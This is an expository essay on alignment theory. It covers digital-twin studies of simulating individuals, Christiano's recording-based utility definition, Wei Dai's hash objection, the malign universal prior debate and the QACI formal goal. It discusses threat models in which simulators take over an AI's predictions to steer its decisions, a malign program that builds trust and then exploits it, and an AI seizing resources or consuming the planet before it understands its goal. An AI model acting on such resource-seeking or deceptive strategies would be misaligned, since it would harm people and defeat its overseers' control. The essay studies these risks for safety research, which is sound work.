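No one has built H for a person. The closest empirical evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a language model a record of one person and ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews to simulate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. The researchers then put each participant's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later.

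The second round matters because people don't always give the same answer twice. Participants repeated about 81% of their earlier answers, and the models matched about 69%. Dividing 69% by 81% gives a score of 0.85, which is the models' accuracy as a share of the participants' own consistency. The corresponding score was 0.80 on a standard personality test, based on correlations, and 0.66 on a set of economic games played for real money.

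The score of 0.85 from a two-hour interview supports Christiano's approach less than it first appears to, because models that received only a few demographic facts, such as age, race and political views, scored about 0.71 on the social survey. Most of the accuracy was therefore available without any information that distinguished a participant from thousands of similar people. The interview added about 0.14, which is a real gain and is the part of the score that bears on picking out an individual.

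In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues assembled a larger set of answers for building models of particular people, which they call digital twins. Their dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions over four sessions, on subjects including personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The last session repeated some earlier tasks to measure consistency. On those tasks, the twins matched about 72% of participants' answers, while the participants matched about 82% of their own earlier answers. The ratio between these figures is similar to the one Park and colleagues found.

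The results were different when Tianyi Peng and colleagues gave the twins new tasks in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, also from 2025. They ran 19 pre-registered studies, with designs fixed in advance, and compared people's answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, so in a simple linear prediction the twins' answers account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Detailed personal data helped the twins capture relative differences between people, but did little to improve predictions of individuals' exact answers.

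A model can have high accuracy and a low correlation. If nine people in ten would return a lost wallet, a model that always predicts "return it" is right 90% of the time but contains no information about any individual. A model with a high accuracy score could therefore still fail as a pointer to Alice, because it might be a good approximation of someone like her while missing what is distinctive about her judgment. Peng and colleagues also found that twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so the quality of the pointer would depend partly on whom it was meant to pick out.

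These studies used language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. But even a much better score would provide little evidence about H. The researchers used no brain data and did not search for the simplest program that fitted an individual's record. They started from a model that had already learned from the writing of a vast number of people, and a transcript only adjusted its answers. A high score would show that a person's survey answers can be predicted from an interview, which is possible without representing anything in the person's brain. Brain imaging could still succeed if interviews failed, since an interview leaves out nearly everything about a brain. The tests also lasted weeks and used questions that people could answer in ordinary life.

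### Wei Dai's hash

Even if H is completely accurate, so that U is exactly the number Alice would have submitted, the AI still has to form beliefs about U before the definition can guide it. Christiano argued that an AI could do this without calculating U, because people can. We can be fairly sure that a definition built on a decent person would count torture as bad, and an AI that can do any reasoning we can would reach the same conclusion.

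Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, objected with a variation on the construction. A cryptographic hash is a string that a computer can easily calculate from a file but can't feasibly turn back into it. Suppose the designers give the AI a hash of Alice's brain imaging instead of the imaging itself, and make the hash long enough that no other candidate file shares it. The definition first searches every possible file for the one with this hash, then continues as before. Since the definition can use unlimited computing power, H and U don't change.

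We can say that torture is probably bad according to U because we know where the hash came from. An AI that has only the formal definition can't say this, because the hash looks like a random string and the AI doesn't have the computing power to recover the file. So two definitions can refer to the same thing even though one of them is useless to the AI that has to follow it. Dai concluded that designers can't safely assume the AI will be able to reason about U as well as they can.

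Christiano's construction supplies the imaging data, and his original essay argued that the AI doesn't need to decode it unaided. It could notice that humans are good at predicting one another and borrow their models, or just ask them. In the discussion, he similarly hoped that an AI as clever as its designers would realize what was going on in the definition, and then learn about it by watching or asking people. Dai, who quoted the essay's argument when he raised the hash, doubted that the AI could do either. To borrow people's models, the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and he thought it implausible that it could get one from imaging data with the computing power it might have at the start. He also wanted to know what the AI would ask and how anyone could answer, given that nobody knows how to formalize what "torture" means.

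Today's language models weaken the second doubt. They can discuss torture in ordinary English without a formal definition, and can predict fairly well what most people would say about it. But even an AI that understands people well still has to connect that knowledge to U by working out that the file in its goal came from a person.

Ordinary investigation might be enough for this, even with the hash. If the AI could search the designers' laboratory, it might find the original imaging file and confirm the match by calculating its hash, which takes seconds. It could then read the label on the scanner and ask who had been inside. But it would need to look for such evidence and treat what it found as information about a purely mathematical object. If the designers had deleted the file, the AI could still learn what the hash was for from their notes, but it would have to trust them.

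The period before the AI can interpret its goal is dangerous. One participant feared that it would begin by seizing resources, perhaps consuming the planet to calculate U, and discover only afterwards that U favoured leaving people alive. Another replied that an AI able to see that taking over our world would serve its goal could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That reply depends on the AI making both discoveries at about the same time. Computing power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI could recognize its value while knowing nothing about Alice.

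## When the simplest program that fits the recordings is not the person

Christiano's 2012 definition uses H, the simplest program that reproduces the recordings of Alice, in place of Alice. Four months earlier, he had described four hazards of specifying a person this way. The best program may describe a whole universe instead of the person in it. Someone with more resources may simulate her and reproduce the recordings, or may control what she experiences. A person who realizes that others are trying to specify her may also act to influence the result.

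### Why a universe can take fewer bits than a brain

A simplicity prior weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they run. An instruction to repeat a step 10¹⁰⁰ times is shorter than one to repeat it 73,820,416 times, so a short program may run for an enormous number of steps.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four programs that could predict what someone types next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third our universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours. Xu thinks the program for our universe is probably shorter than the program for the Earth, because the universe started in a simpler state. But a program that simulates a whole universe also has to specify which part of it is Alice.

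Specifying her position takes few bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸³ litres, and a litre is a little less than the volume of a human brain. Specifying one of those litres takes about 278 bits. The universe is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so specifying one second of its history takes another 59. The total before rounding is roughly 336 bits, or 42 characters of plain text.

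A standalone model of Alice's brain would be far longer. At one bit per synapse, it would take 10¹⁴ bits. Even if compression made it a billion times shorter, it would still take 100,000 bits, about 300 times as many as the address.

The comparison leaves out several parts of the program that simulates the universe. That program has to include the laws of physics and the starting conditions, and nobody knows how short a complete version could be. It also has to convert the state of the matter at that address into keystrokes, which Xu expects to be very complicated. Even if the laws and the conversion took 10,000 bits together, the universe program would still be much shorter than the brain program.

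Chance could matter more than either. If physical events are partly random, the laws and the address don't determine who is in that litre, or whether anyone is. The program then has to specify how the relevant chance events turned out, which takes one bit for every fair coin flip. In the many-worlds interpretation, it has to specify a branch instead, which takes about as many bits. If only one history in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ puts a woman who gives Alice's replies at that address, the program needs another 50,000 bits.

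The standalone model also has to include the results of many of those accidents, such as Alice's genes and memories. In a deterministic universe, the laws would produce them without extra bits, and Christiano described the hazard for that case. In a universe with chance, simulating everything saves only the information that the laws explain. So although a position in the universe takes only 336 bits to specify, the whole-universe program may not be shorter than the standalone model.

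If H were the simplest program that fit the recordings, the woman inside it could be an exact copy of Alice, which would be harmless as long as the definition controlled everything that reached her. But H would also contain everyone else, and their world would continue around her during her centuries of work at the terminal. The building might burn down, or people might launch a superintelligence before she finished, as in the criticism of QACI. The definition would then take its number from whatever was pressing the keys.

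### When someone else supplies the replies

The shortest program that simulates Alice may do so by simulating another universe. Xu explains this with an invented version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a command that runs it. Similarly, the shortest way to specify our universe might be to specify a simpler one in which somebody simulates ours.

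A simulator that can predict Alice's typing could supply the replies itself if the program took its output from a place the simulator controls instead of from her keyboard. Even if the recording contained a million replies, the simulator could reproduce them all and then answer the next question in its own interests. No test on the recording would distinguish this program from one that simulates Alice, because both reproduce it perfectly.

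The simulator could also control what Alice experiences while letting her answer for herself. Specifying what T displays wouldn't necessarily protect her, because if H places her inside the simulator's world, the simulator may be able to change the image between the screen and her eyes.

Christiano's last hazard, which doesn't require a simulator, concerns agents that follow something like timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every computation that resembles it. Such an agent could notice that others were trying to model it and adjust its behaviour to influence them. It might give ordinary answers during the recordings and pursue its own aims only when it found itself at the terminal that sets U. Christiano thought a different measure of complexity or a more specific model of computation might remove some of these hazards, but he saw no ready solution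 to all of them.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

In a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano extended this worry from one agent to civilizations. A malign hypothesis fits the data because agents inside it produce the data to influence whoever relies on it. He argued that such hypotheses might make up the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it for an important decision.

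He later retold the argument as a story in which our descendants discover that their physics is equivalent to a tiny Turing machine, and suspect that they exist inside someone else's calculation of the universal prior. They then use a small fraction of their resources to influence that person.

The argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion, with the main objections after each.

1. Very short programs can simulate universes in which intelligent agents evolve.

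Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Enthusiasts have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, although Xu thinks the true figure could be from 10 to 1,000 bytes.

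The starting pattern is the most doubtful part of this estimate. Eight bytes can describe any pattern in an eight-by-eight square, but nobody has shown that any of these patterns would produce intelligent life. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, adds that life would probably have to evolve fairly quickly, since specifying a very late moment may take many bits. Most enormous numbers take many bits to write, though Xu points out that some take few.

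2. Some of those agents will try to influence people in other universes who rely on the universal prior.

The agents could gain a lot. If someone used the prior to decide which program to run next, the agents might get that person to run a program that served the agents' values, or even contained the agents themselves. The attempt could also take very few resources. Christiano notes that a civilization that made the attempt with a probability of only 1% would reduce the weight of the resulting hypothesis by about 7 bits.

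Wyeth objects that the agents would have to care a great deal about other mathematically possible universes, which may be a philosophical mistake. They could also use the computing power for something they value in their own universe. And if many civilizations tried, their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies to the last objection that weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple civilization may have most of the influence over any given decision. Xu also suggests that a hundred equally powerful rivals could each act with a probability of 1%, which would give each of them a hundredth of the available resources on average.

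The researcher Michael Cohen raises a further objection in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a reply to Christiano. Agents who believe that their world continues only while its output is accurate have a strong reason to keep it accurate, because they expect that deliberately producing a false output would end their world and kill them.

3. The agents can work out who relies on the prior and what data those people have.

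No computer can calculate the universal prior, so agents inside a program can't calculate it or exactly simulate anyone who does. The blogger nostalgebraist raises this problem in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024). The agents could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but they would still need to show that what they learned applied to the real prior. A practical substitute would also favour fast programs, so it would give little weight to a slow simulation of the agents' universe.

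Timing is also a problem. If the substitute runs the agents' own program, their simulation of its user contains a slower simulation of themselves. By the time they see the user read an output, they will have produced it long ago and can no longer change it.

A commenter replied that exact simulation is unnecessary. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. In response, nostalgebraist argued that for some systems, even a very small error can completely change the result. Engineers who leave the thin layer of air next to an aircraft wing out of their model will get the forces on the wing wrong, even though that layer is a tiny part of the surrounding air. It is unclear whether small errors in the agents' approximation would matter this much.

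4. The agents can control the place where their program reads its output.

Agents might understand the physics of their universe perfectly and still not know which part of it becomes output. In Cohen's example, the program has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. This leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Because the output has no effect on anything inside the universe, no experiment can reduce that uncertainty.

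Christiano replied that very few output rules read the pixels of a particular camera on Earth either, so the agents' chances only have to be better than the camera's. The agents can ignore rules they can't exploit and try to satisfy many others at once. For example, they could control the highest-energy events in their universe, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, or build a quadrillion cameras. He thought the rules they could control were far more common than the rules that read one camera. Cohen did not accept this, and Christiano came to suspect that they were considering different questions.

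5. For important data, the malign program is at least as short as the honest one.

The honest program here simulates our universe and reads Alice's typing, so it has to pick out her keyboard from everything else that exists. The malign program doesn't have to do this, because the agents look for important uses of the prior and reproduce the data they find there. Xu estimates that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the agents, and that about one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those decisions, the agents increase their weight there by 30 to 40 bits. Participants in the debate call this the anthropic update.

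Some invented figures show how the comparison works:

| What the program must specify | Bits in the honest program | Bits in the malign program |
|---|---|---|
| The laws and starting conditions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Where to read the output | 336 | 100 |
| How to turn matter into typing | 500 | 0 |
| Which data the agents choose to imitate | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,836 | 1,300 |

With these figures, the malign program is 536 bits shorter. But if the agents had so many targets that choosing Alice's data took 800 bits instead of 200, the honest program would be 64 bits shorter. Nobody knows the real values. They depend partly on the choice of universal machine, and Xu notes that this choice can make a large difference.

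Wei Dai offers a version in which both universes have the same laws. A civilization builds a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet, with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial moments. If each reconstruction's address takes about as many bits as the real planet's, each has about the same weight as the real planet, and together they outweigh it by a trillion to one. Dai's calculation requires that civilizations that reach our stage go on to do this fairly often.

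Wyeth at first objected that the simulators' program would also have to specify our planet, but later decided that most of that information would take no extra bits. The universal prior does not favor data from a computer over data from, say, the inside of a star. The honest program therefore has to use bits to specify where its data come from, whereas simulators who want to influence decisions would imitate only data that someone was using to make them.

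Xu argues that a program which imitates Alice a million times and then stops need not be longer than one that continues to imitate her, because it doesn't need an instruction to stop. The agents' plan to build trust and then exploit it follows from the evolution of their universe, just as a chess player's plans follow from physics without appearing in its equations.

6. So anyone who relies on the universal prior for an important decision may be acting on predictions that the agents control.

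Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that this is an ordinary simulation argument and doesn't depend on the universal prior. Suppose humanity asks a highly intelligent AI, the Oracle, whether its president would later approve of a war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. The Oracle knows that simulating this moment takes few resources, and concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations. It also expects the simulators to favour the aliens. They can show it a president who approves if it recommends surrender and disapproves if it recommends war. The Oracle therefore honestly predicts that surrender will lead to approval, and the real humans lose their territory.

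Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was asking for probabilities when they should have been concerned with expected value. Suppose the Oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a billion times more in the real world. Weighted by probability, the real world gets 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 units of importance, and the simulation gets 0.999. An AI that took this into account would act almost as if the simulation didn't exist. A very large simulation could change the calculation, although Matolcsi expects real worlds to matter more in total.

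### Speed priors and other changes to the prior

If the problem is that short programs can run for an extremely long time, a natural remedy is to penalize running time. A speed prior does this. In the version that Xu describes, it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

weight = 2^−(length + log₂ of the number of steps)

Doubling the running time therefore adds one bit to the time penalty. The penalty is 83 bits for a simulation of Alice's brain that takes 10²⁵ steps and 399 bits for a simulation of a universe that takes 10¹²⁰ steps, a difference of only 316 bits. If the standalone model of the brain is 100,000 bits long, the universe simulation can easily still have the lower total of program length and time penalty.

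The penalty could be much larger if our universe is hard to simulate. The number of steps an ordinary computer needs to track every quantum possibility may grow exponentially with the number of particles. With about 10⁸⁰ particles, the penalty could be around 10⁸⁰ bits. That would rule out the whole-universe program, but also the true account of the world. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post objected to strict time limits for this reason. The search might instead find an efficient general-purpose predictor, which could have its own prior and goals.

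Cohen encountered related objections to the AI design he proposed in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). The AI would answer a person's questions from inside a sealed room, and he aimed to prove that it would eventually not seek power outside. Its prior would give slow models of the world little weight, so it would need evidence before relying on them. Cohen offered prizes for useful comments, and the largest, $120, went to Dai for pointing out that simulated aliens who predict accurately may have a short description. Christiano won $35 for suggesting that such aliens might turn simple models of the world into fast approximations. Cohen later replaced the prior, and the published proof depends on an assumption about how much memory different models need.

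A fast program can also contain a wasteful one, a difficulty Xu credits to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. For example, a quick way to classify images may be to search for a neural network and then use it. Searching for a fast network might take longer than accepting a slower one, so the quickest program overall could use the slower network. Its extra computation might serve some other purpose.

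Xu also considers using very precise details of our history to choose the universal machine at random. Agents who couldn't predict the choice would be unable to concentrate on the versions of the prior that favour them. This defence would fail against a civilization that could simulate our history accurately, or several civilizations that coordinated to cover the different possibilities.

In a review of Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well enough about other civilizations. Kosoy therefore thinks changing the prior doesn't address the real cause, since a speed prior or a neural network could meet all three conditions. Direct reference to observations matters because every honest hypothesis needs bits to specify a bridge rule, and simulators can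 make theirs very short.

One commenter answered that people don't act on such remote arguments, and that none would persuade the commenter to stab a relative. Designers could similarly make an AI stop whenever an unusual theory of reality conflicted with its ordinary motives. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every slight conflict would never do anything. If it ignored slight conflicts, the malign hypotheses could still dominate, because the AI would consider them astronomically more probable.

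### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In an April 2025 post, Wyeth reports a partial change of mind. Wyeth had assumed that the universal prior is a correct way to reason, so if it gave weight to simulators, people should too. Wyeth became less sure of this after conversations at a conference on agent foundations. Solomonoff's method doesn't represent itself as a computer inside the world it predicts, so it may assign a low probability to its own situation and give weight to strange hypotheses that explain it. Simulators might be able to exploit this.

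Wyeth still doubts that the argument works. The simulators need a simple universe, early life, a strong interest in other universes and a lot of computing power, and they may need to coordinate with rivals. Crucial moments also become less frequent over time, because only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. An AI that passed many of them without intervention should gradually conclude that it was not in this kind of simulation, although that might take years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice, and that the question may not matter for alignment.

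In the comments, one participant defended a simplified method that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, and gives each the same initial weight. Its total error can exceed that of any efficient predictor in the set by at most that predictor's description length. A critic replied that this limits how much error occurs, but not when. If the limit is 1,000 bits, a malign program could predict perfectly for years and then make a 20-bit error about the one decision that mattered.

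LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of posts on the subject that its editors last revised in February 2026, lists nothing newer than Wyeth's post. The argument remains informal: its supporters have not shown that malign hypotheses dominate the universal prior, nor have its critics ruled this out.

### What this means for a person defined by recordings

A definition based on recordings is especially vulnerable to this problem. Xu discusses Christiano's suggestion that humanity, if desperate enough, could use the universal prior to construct a utility function to control the entire future. Few decisions could be more attractive to simulators, so Xu expects the result to reflect the values of some simulated universe. Christiano's 2012 construction uses the same kind of search to choose H, which then determines U.

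Longer recordings would exclude programs that imitate Alice badly, but not a civilization that can simulate her accurately, since it could reproduce a lifetime of her typing as easily as an afternoon's. Errors would also be harder to correct than in ordinary prediction. An AI that predicts tomorrow's weather can check its prediction the next day and give less weight to the programs that were wrong. Nobody will ever observe what the real Alice would have typed after centuries with T, so no observation can count against a malign H.

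Matolcsi's solution doesn't help here either. An AI can give more weight to possibilities in which its actions matter more, but the definition selects H by description length alone. If the malign program is one bit shorter than the honest one, H is the malign program, and U is whatever the agents inside it submit.

The designers could make such a narrow defeat less serious by averaging over all the programs that fit, with each program's number limited to between 0 and 1. If malign programs had 30% of the weight, they would control 30% of U. The AI would have to trade off Alice's wishes against those of unknown civilizations, but Alice would not lose all her influence because of a single bit.

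A strict limit on computation might exclude these civilizations. The designers could allow H enough steps to simulate one brain for the required centuries, but too few to simulate a universe until intelligent life evolves. The program could then no longer obtain Alice's brain from the laws of physics and a 336-bit address. It would have to specify her directly, and the prior would favour the simplest version of her that fitted the recordings. That version could easily be one who had never sat with her dying grandfather.

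## Locating a known piece of data instead of a brain

Christiano's definition goes wrong if the simplest program that produces the recordings is a whole universe with Alice somewhere inside it. The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, deliberately starts from whole universes. Tamsin Leake, the founder of the alignment research organization Orthogonal, developed it with her colleague Julia Persson. Their objective picks out a long string of bits that actually existed on a computer, and a second string that somebody would have stored later if the first had been different. It contains no description or recording of Alice, who is involved only as the person who would have read the first string and written the second.

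Using data as the target is a response to the problem of ontology identification. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023) argues that a goal pointing at something inside an AI's model is likely to break when the AI changes its ontology. In the discussion below it, a reply on Orthogonal's behalf says diamond maximization is harder than alignment because it needs a definition of diamond that works in any physics. A string of bits needs no such definition, because 10110 is the same string whether it is encoded in magnetic grains, trapped electrons or cells in the Game of Life.

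### Alice and the random file

Suppose Alice's computer generates a random file of several gigabytes, and she looks at it immediately. If it looks like noise, she does nothing, but if it contains a readable question, she spends about a week on an answer and stores it in another file. In the actual world the file is noise, as it was almost certain to be. The objective concerns the week that would have followed if the file had instead contained "return a good scoring of actions" followed by zeros.

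The designers start the AI only after the real week is over, so it can't influence the Alice who would have answered. They also fix the opening question themselves, so the AI can't choose one that would manipulate her. In a dialogue explaining the plan, Leake describes an AI that takes a single action, such as running one Linux command, and then halts. (She expects the command to build and start a better AI.) Alice therefore only has to provide a function that scores each available action between 0 and 1, rather than U(w), which rates every possible world.

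### World-states and their futures

Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* builds the formal version from basic set theory, beginning with world-states. A world-state s is a complete snapshot of some universe at one step of a computation. Every universe has an initial state α, which also determines how the universe develops. A function F takes a state and returns a weight for each state that might come later, so F(s)(s′) is the weight of s′ as a future of s.

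To show that such a function could exist, they sketch one using a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealized quantum computer that can run any quantum program. They use a quantum machine to avoid the exponential running times that cause trouble for speed priors. Some starting tape for this machine will run our physics. A state n steps ahead gets weight proportional to 1/n². If it took 10¹²⁰ steps to reach Alice, this rule would penalize her by about 797 bits. Leake considered halving the weight at each step instead, but a state 1,000 steps away would then weigh 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, rather than one in a million. She argues that anything exponentially unlikely should count as not existing, so a rule that made our world exponentially unlikely would be a bad one.

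The definition also needs a measure of how much history two states have in common:

S(s, s′) = sum over earlier states p of F(α)(p) × F(p)(s) × F(p)(s′)

Each term is large when p is a likely state of the universe and leads easily to both s and s′. Two states that separated a minute ago score high because they share a recent p. A state with Alice in it and a state in which life never began share only distant predecessors, so they score lower.

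### Taking one string out and putting another in

Let q be the random file, with a length of n bits. The definition searches for pairs of programs. A decoder d takes a world-state apart, and a re-encoder e puts one together:

d(s) = (q, r)
γ(b) = e(b, r)

Here r is everything in the world-state except the file, and b is any other string of n bits. The counterfactual insertion function γ must return the real world-state when given the real file, so γ(q) = s. Given another string, it returns a world-state in which that string has replaced the file, and d must be able to read the new string from it. If d and e work as the designers hope, γ("return a good scoring of actions") is a world-state in which the disk in Alice's office holds that question.

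Many pairs of programs will pass these tests, so each insertion function gets a weight. With the notation slightly simplified:

weight of γ = sum of K(d, e) × δ(s) × average over b of [ S(s, γ(b)) / (t_d + t_e) ]

The sum runs over all the pairs and world-states that produce γ. The other symbols are as follows.

- K(d, e) is the simplicity of the pair, roughly 2 to the power of minus its description length. Information that d and e both use counts only once.
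- δ(s) is the weight of s in the stretch of time that the search covers, such as the futures of some earlier state.
- S(s, γ(b)) is the shared history of the real state and the altered one.
- t_d and t_e are the running times of the two programs when they handle the altered state.

Without the shared history, e could satisfy the tests by returning a world that contained the new string but differed from ours in everything else. The average over b is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Nearly all strings of n bits are noise, so a re-encoder that worked properly on noise but rearranged the world whenever the string was readable English would have an almost perfect average. It would be penalized only for the extra bits it needs to recognize English.

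Dividing by the running time has the same effect as a speed prior, so a pair that takes a million steps is penalized by about 20 bits. The remainder r adds no penalty, however large it is, because d gets it from the world.

For each pair, the search keeps only the world-states with the highest weight δ among those where the pair works. Since δ falls with time, this should select the earliest match. If a decoder finds q on Alice's disk on Monday, and would also find it on a thousand disks that a later AI has filled with copies, only the Monday match counts. But because the rule applies to each pair separately, it doesn't stop a forger from putting q somewhere that a different, shorter decoder can find. Any scheme that weights instances of Alice by the simplicity of their addresses has this weakness.

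### How long the string has to be

A short string will turn up by accident. If a decoder could read a string from any of 2⁸⁰ places, and their contents are random, the expected number of accidental copies of an n-bit string is 2⁸⁰ × 2⁻ⁿ.

| Length of the string | Expected accidental copies |
|---|---|
| 64 bits | 65,536 |
| 80 bits | 1 |
| 128 bits | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 256 bits | about 10⁻⁵³ |

Memory with 2⁸⁰ starting positions would hold about 150 billion terabytes. A search through a whole universe covers far more. If each litre of the observable universe held one readable string for each second of its history, there would be about 2³³⁶ strings, and even a particular 256-bit string would appear about 2⁸⁰ times by chance. A one-gigabyte file has 8 billion bits, so neither search is nearly large enough for a particular file of that size to turn up by chance.

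A false match can also occur because the decoder supplies the string itself. In the simplest case, the decoder prints q whatever the state of the world. This decoder fails the reinsertion test, because it still prints q after e has inserted a question. A slightly more complex decoder passes. Suppose q is 1011, and some irrelevant patch of the world reads 0110. The decoder contains the mask 1101 and flips each bit of the patch where the mask has a 1, which gives 1011. To insert the question 0001, the re-encoder applies the same mask and writes 1100 into the patch, which the decoder then correctly reads as 0001. With a suitable mask, this works on a cloud or a rock, as Putnam's labels did.

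The mask has to be as long as the string, which makes the cheat long. In the last section, the invented figures for the honest program were 336 bits for an address and 500 bits for turning matter into typing. If a true decoder for Alice's disk needs the same, it takes 836 bits. Suppose the cheat takes 100 bits plus the mask.

| Length of the string | True decoder | Decoder with a mask | Shorter by |
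|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 836 bits | 356 bits | 480 bits, in favour of the mask |
| 1,000 bits | 836 bits | 1,100 bits | 264 bits, in favour of the truth |
| 8 billion bits | 836 bits | 8 billion bits | about 8 billion bits, in favour of the truth |

A 256-bit string, which was long enough to rule out chance in the smaller search, is therefore much too short. A safe string must be longer than the whole description of its true location, and hard to compress, because a cheating decoder could contain a compressed version. A random file is ideal, since fewer than one random string in 1,000 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself. Leake makes the general point in the dialogue that when the string is complex and longer decoders are penalized, the weight goes to programs that find the string's complexity in the world.

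### Fixing the setting with two observations

The random file identifies a place in some universe, but nothing about it is specific to Earth. Leake and Persson therefore add two more strings, called observations, which they say would probably contain a full explanation of QACI with the mathematics, the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and a copy of a language model. The designers produce one observation before Alice's computer generates q, and the other, which is mostly the same material with newer content, after q exists but before they launch the AI.

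The definition locates the earlier observation, looks for q in its future, and requires the later observation to come after q. Leake considers searching for q in both the future of the earlier observation and the past of the later one, but doubts that this suits a search meant to return the very first match. The condition compares two weights instead:

F(s_q)(s₂) > F(s₂)(s_q)

In this formula, s_q is the state that contains q and s₂ is the state that contains the later observation. The inequality holds if s₂ lies in the future of s_q more than s_q lies in the future of s₂. A character in Leake's dialogue admits that this is "a bit hacky", but the inequality does exclude a copy of q that someone forges after the designers have finished, unless the forger also supplies a later observation to follow it.

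All these locations can share information. The definition weights each hypothesis by the simplicity of a common part ξ, which might describe how to read a computer's memory out of the laws of physics. Each location then only has to specify a computer, a time and a range of memory. With the same invented figures, four separate decoders (one each for the two observations, the question and the answer) would take 4 × 836 = 3,344 bits, while a shared 500-bit method and four addresses would take 1,844. Sharing also makes it more likely that the search finds the answer in the same way as the question. Leake rejects letting ξ draw on the observations without counting the bits needed to specify them, because decoders could then print the observations as constants without reading them from the world.

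The definition contains no words that work like "this" or "here". The AI isn't told that the world in the mathematics is the one it is running in, and Leake says that, conceptually, it doesn't need to know. QACI is therefore a purely general description, the kind Strawson thought could never guarantee a unique referent. A duplicate region would do no harm here, though, because its Alice would give the same answer to the same question. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer*, a defence of QACI from April 2024, makes a related comparison with the view that we refer to things through descriptions. Someone can refer to "the contents of the box I see in front of me" without knowing what is in the box, and a definition can similarly refer to a person's values without listing them. The box example relies on the speaker's position relative to the box, however, and QACI has to use several gigabytes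 of data in place of that relation.

### Why the answers need a signature

The designers know q and the observations in advance, but nobody knows what Alice would have written. A search of the week after the question for any string at all would return whichever strings were easiest to find, such as a run of zeros. Alice must therefore mark her answer. She attaches a long signature, a string that a fixed procedure calculates from a starting value. Leake suggests a cryptographic hash of the answer together with some information closely tied to our world. If a is an answer and Sign(a) is the answer with its signature, then:

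A(b)(a) = total weight of all the places where Sign(a) appears in the futures of γ(b)

A(b) assigns a weight to each possible answer to question b. The weights may add up to much less than 1, and their total indicates how easy it is to find any signed answer.

A short program can calculate a signature, but not a random file. The length penalty that protects q doesn't work here, because a cheating decoder could contain its own answer, calculate the matching signature, and use the result as a mask on a blank stretch of memory. Leake and Persson therefore require a signature that takes longer to calculate than a correct decoder could be allowed to run. The designers must also be able to calculate the signature, while the AI must be unable to do so by any trick. Leake and Persson's example is a calculation that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to classical ones. They provisionally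 set a length for the signature and say that if it isn't enough, no manageable length would be.

The formula penalizes running time but sets no limit on it, so the signature has to require an extremely large number of steps. Suppose the true location of Alice's answer takes 100 bits beyond the shared part, and its decoder runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, which adds 40 bits for a total of 140. The cheat takes 60 bits plus the penalty for the signature's running time. If the signature needs 2⁶⁰ steps, the cheat's total is 120 bits, so the formula selects it by a margin of 20. If the signature needs 2¹²⁰ steps, the cheat's total is 180 bits, and the formula selects the true location by a margin of 40. No ordinary computer that Alice could use will ever finish 2¹²⁰ steps, so a procedure that is easy only for quantum machines is appealing. Nobody has specified one that meets all the requirements.

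### From an answer to a score

The definition treats the answer as an expression in a formal language and skips any answer that isn't a valid function over actions. It then averages over everything that remains uncertain. For an action x and an opening question b₀:

Score(x) = sum over hypotheses of (weight of the hypothesis) × sum over answers a of Â(b₀)(a) × a(x)

A hypothesis here consists of an initial state, a shared part ξ, and locations for q and both observations. Â is A with its weights scaled up so that they sum to 1, and a(x) is the score Alice's function gives the action. The AI estimates Score(x) as well as it can and takes the action with the highest estimate.

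A week is very little time to decide how a powerful AI should act. But Alice can return an expression that uses QACI to ask her a new question, which can be a page of notes on her progress. The next Alice starts from the same Monday morning, reads the notes and continues the work. This allows a thousand weeks of work without any Alice spending more than a week on it, which avoids Christiano's difficulty with a mind that spends centuries at a terminal. The expression can also contain calculations that no real computer could finish, and Alice gets the results without waiting.

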